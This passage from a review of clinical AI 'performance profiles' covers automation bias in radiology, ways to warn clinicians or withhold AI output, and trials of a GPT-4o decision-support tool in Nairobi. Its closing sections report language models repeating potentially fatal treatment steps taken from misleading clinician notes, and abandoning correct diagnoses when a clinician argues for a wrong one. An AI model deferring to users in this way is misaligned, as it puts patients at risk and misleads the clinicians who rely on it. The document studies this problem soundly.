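The evidence for performance charts is weaker. Chen, Luo and Sra list charts in their abstract among the features that significantly improved accuracy, but in their results section they describe the effect as borderline (p = 0.092). They also report a significant fall in trust inconsistently, linking it to the charts in their table but to a different feature, in which the AI asked users questions, in the text. AI confidence levels had a clearer effect on accuracy (p = 0.004), but each feature was tested with 18 participants, so that result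 needs repeating too.

Of the four studies, only the parole study gave participants information about groups. Participants read short profiles of people and decided whether to grant them parole. They did this alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a picture of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so those histories could not explain any difference in decisions between groups.

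The researchers balanced the AI's recommendations themselves and produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so the figures could not have helped anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one. They may have reminded people to think about fairness. This would fit the finding that decisions showed less sex bias as well as less ethnic bias than when people worked alone, even though the pictures were only about ethnicity. The balanced recommendations may account for much of this reduction, since Daish and colleagues describe the additional gain from the pictures as marginal. The study is evidence that a message about bias can influence decisions, but not that people can use an accurate profile to judge individual outputs.

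### Radiologists who learned how they compared with the AI

The prostate study tested practising radiologists from the United States and Europe. In the first part, each radiologist read 75 MRI scans, decided whether the patient had significant cancer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. At least 30 days later, the radiologists received figures for their own accuracy, the AI's and the two combined. To confirm that they had looked at the figures, they had to answer a question about them before continuing. They then read 100 scans, half of them repeats, with the AI's answer shown from the start.

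In the first part, the radiologists were 63.2% accurate alone and 66.2% with the AI, which was 69.3% accurate by itself. In the second part, their accuracy was 69.6% and the AI's was 76.0%. The feedback may not explain their higher score, because the AI also did better on the second set of scans. On the 50 scans that appeared in both parts, the radiologists' AUC with the AI barely changed.

The feedback included the radiologists' own accuracy, which the dermatologists in the web experiment did not have. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on average, so the figures would have favoured it for many of them. Following it every time would have raised accuracy in the second part by more than 6 percentage points. The radiologists followed it more often than before, but still overruled it too often to match its accuracy.

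It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the feedback, because Chen, Liu and colleagues changed two things at once. The radiologists received feedback, and they also saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. One change could have helped while the other did harm. With eight radiologists, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

The radiologists could learn from overall figures that they were overruling the AI too often, but not which scans to overrule it on. Their disagreements with the AI did contain useful information, because a majority vote of several radiologists, each working with the AI, could outperform the AI alone. A detailed performance profile might help an individual radiologist identify the scans where overruling the AI is worthwhile.

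The first 75 scans would have been too few to build a detailed performance profile of the AI. It gave 19 false alarms, enough for a rough look at what they had in common. But it missed only four of the 23 cancers, not enough to tell which kinds it tends to miss.

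## Wrong outputs that clinicians follow, and warnings at the moment of use

The last two premises of the argument for profiles are that a clinician who has read about a tool's weakness can recognise a risky case when it arrives, and that she has a better option than following the tool. Researchers have tested how clinicians handle such cases by showing them wrong outputs. These experiments did not test profiles, but they indicate what a profile would have to achieve.

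### Mammograms on which the AI missed the cancer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how the radiologists put each mammogram into a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for deciding what happens next, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from almost 80% to less than 20%.

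These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also widen them by helping radiologists who would have made a mistake alone. To measure the harm separately, researchers need the same radiologist's reading of the same mammogram without the AI.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared how ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme assessed 60 cases with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the cases alone while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's tool, which marked every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose cases with many AI errors. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm for 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

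| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity where the AI raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |
| Times the eye settled on a spot, per second, for cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Average time on each spot where the AI raised a false alarm | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The typical reader missed almost half of the cancers she would have found without the AI. Taib attributes this to reduced search effort, in a comment quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026). But the readers' eyes settled only about 6% less often, which seems too small a change to explain all the misses. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports shorter fixations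 for missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for false alarms.

Oddly, the readers were more accurate with the AI's false alarms than without the AI. On one normal mammogram with three AI marks, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The readers may have been less inclined to recall women in the second round, whatever the AI showed, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Every reader did the unaided round first, and no group read the cases twice without the AI, so such a shift could explain some of the 32-point fall.

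False alarms can be harder to resist in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. A warning about false alarms might therefore help a trainee looking for aneurysms but not a senior colleague.

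### How much this matters in ordinary screening

The mammography test contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. In the Johns Hopkins study, about 8 in 1,000 women had cancer, and the tool caught about 92% of cancers in the comparison group. If readers in such a clinic found 39% of the cancers the tool missed instead of 71%, they would miss about one extra cancer for every 5,000 women.

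The benefits of the AI could easily be larger than that harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, or seven more per 5,000. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with the AI. The comparison is rough because the tools and populations differ, but it suggests that automation bias is a reason to improve AI-supported screening rather than abandon it. Sánchez also rates the evidence of harm as weaker than the evidence of benefit, because the harm appears mainly in small or non-randomised studies.

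Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that radiologists had a higher AUC with the AI. According to DOTmed, low AI scores appeared to reassure the radiologists, so they moved through normal cases more quickly. This saves time when the score is right, but the same habit could produce the misses in the British study when the score is wrong.

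### Whether the readers had something better to do

When the AI missed a cancer, the British readers would have done better to use their own judgment, which found 71% of the missed cancers. But they had no way to tell which mammograms these were. A profile would have helped only if the missed cancers tended to share a feature that a reader could see, such as a biopsy clip. Otherwise it could offer little more than an overall miss rate, and the reader would have to search every unmarked mammogram as carefully as if she had no AI. Hall gives roughly this advice, which is sound, but following it means losing some of the time a reader might hope to save on unmarked cases.

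The 71% also overstates how well readers compare with the AI, because the researchers picked cancers the AI had missed, so any reader who found even one did better. A hospital has to choose a rule before it knows who has cancer, so the better choice depends on how readers and the tool compare across a whole group. In the large British screening study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. In American data reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), by contrast, radiologists found 88.6% of cancers on ordinary digital mammograms, while an AI's "elevated risk" category included 74.4%. The British researchers followed women for 39 months and the Americans for one year, which probably explains much of the difference in the human figures. Whether clinicians should trust their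 own reading over the AI's could therefore vary between hospitals.

Another option is to have a second person read the case. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion, so readers can be suitably sceptical of an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

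### Biased advice that clinicians could have recognised

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the situation profiles are meant for, because it used AI designed to perform poorly on a recognisable kind of patient. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause.

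The clinicians judged two cases alone and then six with an AI. The AI was a standard model in three of the six and one the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. One biased model, described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age.

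| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the heatmaps, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the illness.

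A profile might have done better here than in the mammography study. It could have included the line "In patients aged 80 or over, a high pneumonia score is not evidence of pneumonia." If a model gives nearly all such patients a high score, the likelihood ratio of that score is close to 1, and the clinician should keep her own estimate. Age is on every chart, so she could recognise these patients. Her own judgement would also be a better guide than the score, since clinicians were right 73% of the time alone. She could read in the profile that the score is worthless for these patients, whereas with a heatmap she would have to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and work this out herself.

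Nobody has run this experiment, and there are two reasons for doubt. First, lay people who read that an AI was usually wrong about a type of hotel review did not always know how to respond. Second, the researchers knew about the bias because they had created it, but a hospital would have to find it first, though testing the tool by age band would probably reveal a fault this large.

Explanations do seem to help in some settings. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with an AI, and with an AI and heatmaps. On cases with deliberately misleading advice, the heatmaps roughly halved the rate of automation bias from 36.1%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* adds that the rate among junior readers fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Breast radiologists routinely judge whether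 a particular spot looks like cancer, so they can check a highlighted spot. The hospital clinicians had less practice with X-rays and were given a less familiar kind of clue. General education about AI may not make up for this, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Radiologists who gain and radiologists who lose

Readers of the same profile don't all need the same advice. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI. Researchers later analysed 140 of the radiologists individually, measuring how far each one's stated probabilities for 15 findings were from the experts' on a scale of 0 to 100.

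Across all findings, the AI's effect on each radiologist's error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4. Unaided, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect on judging whether the X-ray was abnormal at all ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of this spread must be chance, because most of the radiologists read only 30 cases with the AI and 30 without, so the researchers pulled each person's result towards the average. After this adjustment, the AI reduced error by an average of 0.47 points in the half who benefited more and increased it by 0.36 in the other half.

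An instruction such as "give the tool more weight" could help a radiologist who ignores good outputs but harm one who already accepts bad ones. A department would find it hard to tell which radiologists are which, because years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

Radiologists' unaided accuracy also did little to predict how much they gained from the AI. When the researchers measured unaided error and gain on separate cases, the relationship across all findings was no longer significant. The two had seemed related when measured on the same cases, but someone who reads a case unusually badly by chance will probably read it better the next time, with or without an AI.

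This can be consistent with the aneurysm and BI-RADS experiments, in which inexperienced readers were more easily misled, because the experiments measured different things. A reader who follows the AI more loses more when it is wrong but gains more when it is right, and the two effects can cancel out over a mixture of cases.

The AI's accuracy on the case was a better predictor of how much radiologists gained from its help. They gained more where the AI's error was smaller, across all findings combined and on about half of the individual findings. This is mildly encouraging for profiles, since it suggests that a department should pay more attention to where the tool is accurate than to how senior the radiologist is. The department would also need records of a radiologist's own decisions to tell her whether she follows the tool too often or too rarely.

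### Four ways to act without relying on memory

A radiologist who has to remember a weakness will sometimes forget it. Software can apply the knowledge for her at the moment she reads the scan. Suppose the invented tool has just cleared a patient with an implant, a group in which 14% of cleared patients are ill. A hospital has at least four options:

| Option | What the radiologist sees | Main cost |
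|---|---|---|
| Warning | The negative output, with a note about implants | People stop reading notes that appear too often |
| Case-level probability | A 14% risk of disease | A wrong probability can be as persuasive as a right one |
| Selective prediction | A message that the tool is withholding its output | She may take the message to mean that the patient is well |
| Blocked use | A notice that the tool does not analyse patients with implants | She loses the tool's correct outputs too |

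### Warnings on affected cases

A warning leaves the decision with the clinician and is the easiest option to add. Its main risk is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because there are so many. This is why clinicians in the Dutch interviews disagreed about pop-ups.

How soon fatigue sets in will depend partly on how precisely the hospital targets the warning. A warning shown whenever the invented tool cleared a patient would appear on 8,174 of 10,000 scans, and only 2% of those patients would be ill. Limiting it to cleared patients with an implant would reduce that to 650 scans, and 90 of those patients, or about one in seven, would be ill. Radiologists have a reasonable chance of staying attentive to a warning that is justified that often. But if the tool had five weaknesses of the same size, warnings could appear on almost a third of all scans.

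The warning also depends on the implant being in the patient's record. If the record omits it for one patient in five, no warning would appear for 18 of the 90 ill patients. A radiologist used to the warning might then assume from its absence that the tool is reliable for this patient, and look less carefully than if the hospital had never introduced the warning.

The experiments on behaviour descriptions come closest to testing warnings at the moment of use, because each description appeared with the item it applied to. Since the participants were lay people and the benefits were inconsistent, the case for warnings on clinical tools rests mostly on plausibility.

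### Probabilities for individual cases

Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is in each output. Confidence shown as a probability needs no separate alert and, unlike a standard warning, can vary from patient to patient.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with other kinds of support. The participants were university students, so the results are better evidence about the forms of support than about clinicians. In one experiment, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. A fifth worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap or the probability of each possible answer. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

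The students solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, and no form of support was significantly better than showing only the AI's answer. Students who saw probabilities did best, solving 37.5% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 16.2% for students who read explanations. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across the four groups), and each group had only 20 people.

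In the second experiment, 80 students, 20 in each group, answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| What students saw | Final accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
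| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the AI's explanations were clearly best, and the probabilities did not improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues note that the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on this test, so students often had no sign that an answer was wrong. On the visual puzzles, the AI had usually spread its probabilities over several answers. The two experiments also used different AIs and different kinds of explanation, so they can't show why the results differed. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

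In an earlier experiment by the same team, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. If a hospital asked its radiologists whether such explanations helped, their answers could easily be misleading.

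A probability is more useful to clinicians when it reflects the tool's weak spots. The pathology tool's low confidence scores did so, but the mammography tool's elevated scores for women with biopsy clips did not. When a probability does not reflect the weak spots, the remedy is to recalculate it for each patient group. For the invented tool, software could replace "negative" with "14% risk" for a patient with an implant and "1% risk" for one without, so the radiologist would benefit from the profile without reading it.

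She would still have to combine that figure with her own impression of the scan, which the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did badly. How the figure is labelled also matters. In a second experiment with hospital clinicians, Jabbour's team showed scores from 0 to 100 that looked like probabilities but had been rescaled so that 50 was always the cut-off for a positive prediction. The share of patients the models marked as positive matched the share who had the disease in the team's data, which was only 8% for COPD. A clinician who read a COPD score of 55 as a 55% chance of the disease could have been very wrong about the patient's risk.

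### Withholding the output

That second experiment tested selective prediction, in which a tool withholds some outputs so that they can't mislead clinicians. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that clinicians who see no output decide as they would have without an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

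The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Each clinician reviewed nine cases from a set of 45, all based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was a cause. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians rated how likely each illness was and chose among the matching treatments (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids).

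All the clinicians judged the first three patients without the AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the predictions the researchers judged harmful. Three of the six patients had at least one such prediction. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

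The results below cover only the 28 of 135 predictions that the researchers marked for withholding. About nine in ten of these were wrong.

| | Clinician alone | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
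| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Illnesses that clinicians missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Illnesses that clinicians diagnosed wrongly | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

\* Significantly different from the clinician alone.

Withholding the bad predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians still left out 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did when working alone. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, though that increase was not significant.

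The researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, and by that measure withholding worked almost perfectly, with clinicians correct 62% of the time compared with 63% when they worked alone. The paper puts treatment first because treatment is what affects the patient. That is a fair reason, but the harm to treatment is less firmly established than if the researchers had chosen treatment as the main outcome beforehand.

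With the message, clinicians missed more illnesses than they did alone and wrongly diagnosed fewer, which suggests that they took it as a weak "no". Jabbour and colleagues offer this explanation and also suggest that the predictions still on screen may have drawn attention to the other illnesses. The clinicians had ticked a box to say they understood the message, but this evidently did not determine how they used it.

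Withholding a bad prediction was still better than showing it, because clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments and left out needed ones about equally often. The other 107 predictions were 91% accurate on average, and everyone with the AI saw them. For these, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians working without the AI, 81% for the group that saw every prediction and 83% for the group with some predictions withheld. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives rough overall accuracies of 73% without the AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with some withheld.

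The damage may also be avoidable. The rate of omitted treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. If the difference is real, practising with the message might prepare clinicians better than ticking a box.

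A real tool couldn't match this performance, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They hid about nine wrong predictions for every right one. A hospital that used a profile instead would be much less precise. If it withheld every output for patients with implants, it would hide 770 correct outputs from the invented tool to avoid 230 wrong ones. If it withheld only the negative outputs, which are the real problem, radiologists would soon learn that a withheld output meant the tool had cleared the patient. A warning would give them the same information more openly.

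### Blocking use outside the tested population

Blocking goes further than a warning because it stops the software from analysing a whole class of patients. It makes most sense when nobody has tested the tool on those patients, as with the sepsis model whose label warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. The hospital may lose an unknown number of correct outputs, but it has no evidence that the tool would be useful for those patients.

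For a group the hospital has tested, such as patients with implants, whether to block the tool should depend on how well radiologists do with and without it. The invented tool finds 210 of the 300 ill patients in that group. If radiologists find 280 without it, blocking it would do little harm. If they find 180, and the tool catches many of those they miss, blocking it to avoid automation bias would leave ill patients undiagnosed.

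Blocking could have an advantage over selective prediction because a blocked tool shows nothing at all. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians saw some predictions for a patient but not others, which may have drawn their attention to the illnesses shown. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding the output reduced the harm from wrong outputs. Nobody knows whether clinicians would respond the same way.

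A blocked tool must also show clearly that it has not analysed the case, or clinicians may take a missing flag for a negative result, as they could have done with the scans that the lung-clot tool never analysed. Showing "Not analysed" is therefore safer than leaving a blank space. Even a clear notice won't stop a user who can type in a younger age. A block that reads the age or the ward directly from the patient's record would be harder to get round, but it would also stop a doctor who had a good reason to make an exception.

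## Performance profiles for language models that advise clinicians

The invented scan tool only flags or clears each patient, so a hospital can count its misses and false alarms. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, responds to whatever a clinician types, such as a request for possible diagnoses or a referral letter. Each response is free text that can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and repeating the request may produce a different response.

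Much of the performance profile used for other AI tools also applies to a language model that advises clinicians. A hospital can test the model separately on heart disease and skin disease, on diagnosis and drug doses, on questions in English and Swahili, and on children and pregnant women. But no single sensitivity and specificity can describe the model, because those figures require a yes-or-no question and a fixed threshold, which open questions don't have.

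| Part of the profile | Tool that reads scans | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One, chosen by the maker | Diagnosis, choice of tests, treatment, letters and more |
| Patient group | Features in the record | The same features, if the model receives them |
| Conditions of use | Scanner, ward, image quality | Language, the software around the model, what the clinician types |
| Type of error | Missed case or false alarm | Omissions, wrong statements, invented facts, harmful advice |
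| Threshold | A cut-off score | None, unless the designers make the model choose from fixed outputs |

### Traffic lights in Nairobi

AI Consult is a tool whose designers did make the model choose from fixed outputs. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Each time a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to a language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

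- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing.

Penda set the thresholds between the colours by giving the model instructions in ordinary language, with examples of each colour, and changed them when the alerts proved unhelpful. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, but Penda became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because clinicians were getting too many pop-ups. Editing the instructions therefore changes the tool's error rates even if the model stays the same.

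*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to have access. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The model also ran for the clinicians without access, but its output was hidden from them, so the researchers knew which colours they would have seen. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

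A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March, after a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. That means diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits instead of 35%. OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physicians.

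### What each colour was worth

The researchers also compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour the model gave in each visit. This comparison gives a small performance profile of the tool's colour signals.

| Share of visits with an error in | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
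| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A clinician can read this much as she would read predictive values. Red is a reason to reconsider the diagnosis, but about one in five green visits still had a diagnostic error, and one in three had a treatment error. For the choice of tests, the colours made no significant difference, so she should not take green as a sign that she has ordered the right tests.

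The table omits the number of visits behind each percentage, but the confidence intervals for diagnosis imply about 300 red visits, 1,400 yellow and 1,200 green. On those rough numbers, only a sixth of the diagnostic errors were rated red, and more than a quarter were rated green. The rest were rated yellow, which clinicians were free to ignore. A green rating multiplied the odds of an error by about 0.6. A negative output from the invented tool is more reassuring even in group B, where the tool is weak, because it multiplies the odds of disease by 0.375.

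So many errors probably remained under green for several reasons. Diagnostic errors were common to begin with. The model could read only what the clinician had typed, so it could not flag a symptom she never asked about. It also missed problems that were in the notes. Penda's safety reports describe a patient in early pregnancy who got an unsuitable medicine, and the tool did not suggest a safer one.

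Some of the errors may also have been differences of opinion. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more than chance on whether the diagnosis contained an error (a kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scale also covered missed secondary conditions, such as anaemia in a patient with a chest infection, so the 20.5% is not the share of patients whose main diagnosis was wrong.

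The figures also depend on who is using the tool. They pool clinicians who could see and respond to the colours with those who never saw them. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the first response for any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned from it. If clinicians make fewer errors, a green rating is less likely to hide one, just as a negative scan is more reassuring when the disease is rarer.

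### A later trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, again with GPT-4o, at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

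Red alerts gave sound advice 92% of the time, and 46.2% of them came from visits that contained a diagnostic error. The figures differ because an alert can give good advice about a missing detail even when the diagnosis is acceptable. Either figure could be called the alerts' accuracy, but a profile that listed only "red alerts: 92% accurate" would lead clinicians to think they had made diagnostic errors far more often than they had.

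The trial also broke some results down by condition and found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. Clinicians with the AI identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). That could be due to chance, given the many comparisons, but it is worth checking before anyone relies on the tool for diabetes.

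Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, favouring the AI, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) is also consistent with no effect. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes a co-author's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### What the clinician types

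A mammogram does not change with the radiologist's opinion of it, but a clinician who consults a language model often includes her own suspicions. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect on 21 configurations of eight models. They used 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked each model for a list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The model received one of three inputs:

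1. The facts of the case alone.
2. The facts plus an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps.
3. The facts plus the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

The researchers ran each case 20 times per input. They told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

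With the expert's notes, the correct diagnosis appeared on the models' lists more often by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must be copying, since the answer was in the notes. With the misleading notes, it appeared less often by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The average hides large differences:

| Model | Change with misleading notes, in percentage points |
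|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low and high reasoning | −0.7 and +0.2 |

"Reasoning" here means that the model generates intermediate working before it answers. Hospitals and software companies can often choose how much reasoning the model does, and more reasoning usually makes answers slower and more expensive. This setting mattered a good deal for GPT-5 and Qwen3, so a model's name alone does not fully identify what somebody tested.

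A model's accuracy can depend on what the user enters, so a profile should report whether the testers entered only the facts or also a clinician's opinion, and how good that opinion was. GPT-5 without reasoning listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time from the facts alone and 65.1% of the time with misleading notes. A profile that reported only the first figure would be too optimistic for a junior doctor who enters a mistaken opinion, and she may be the person who most needs help.

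AI Consult always receives the clinician's opinion, because its job is to check that opinion. It also ran on GPT-4o, the model whose answers worsened most when it was given misleading notes. These two facts may explain some of the errors in cases it marked green, but nobody has tested this, and criticising a diagnosis is a different task from producing a list.

### Harmful suggestions that come back

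The misleading notes also contained next steps that could hurt the patient. Clinicians graded 246 of these by the worst outcome they might cause, from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs. On their high reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. These percentages are based on only 27 steps, and a clinician who asks once is less likely to see a given step than one who asks 20 times.

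Given this variation between runs, one remedy is to keep only the steps that appear in more than half of them. On average across the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps from the expert's notes. But it requires running the model many times for each question.

A simpler remedy is for the clinician to admit doubt. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a statement of uncertainty to the clinician's notes, telling the model that the user was inexperienced, or both. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. Mildly and moderately harmful steps became much rarer. In GPT-5, however, potentially fatal steps did not reliably decrease, and one version of the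 remedy made them more common.

The study has clear limits. The journal publishes unusual cases, some of which may have been in the models' training data. A medical student drafted the misleading steps, and a clinician checked them. The researchers did find similar effects when they tested GPT-4o on notes that 28 clinicians had written about six other cases. However, they didn't measure whether any clinician would have followed the answers.

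### How much a model's agreement is worth

A clinician who disagrees with a model can argue with it. In another part of the study, the researchers did this, arguing for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
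| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 4 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

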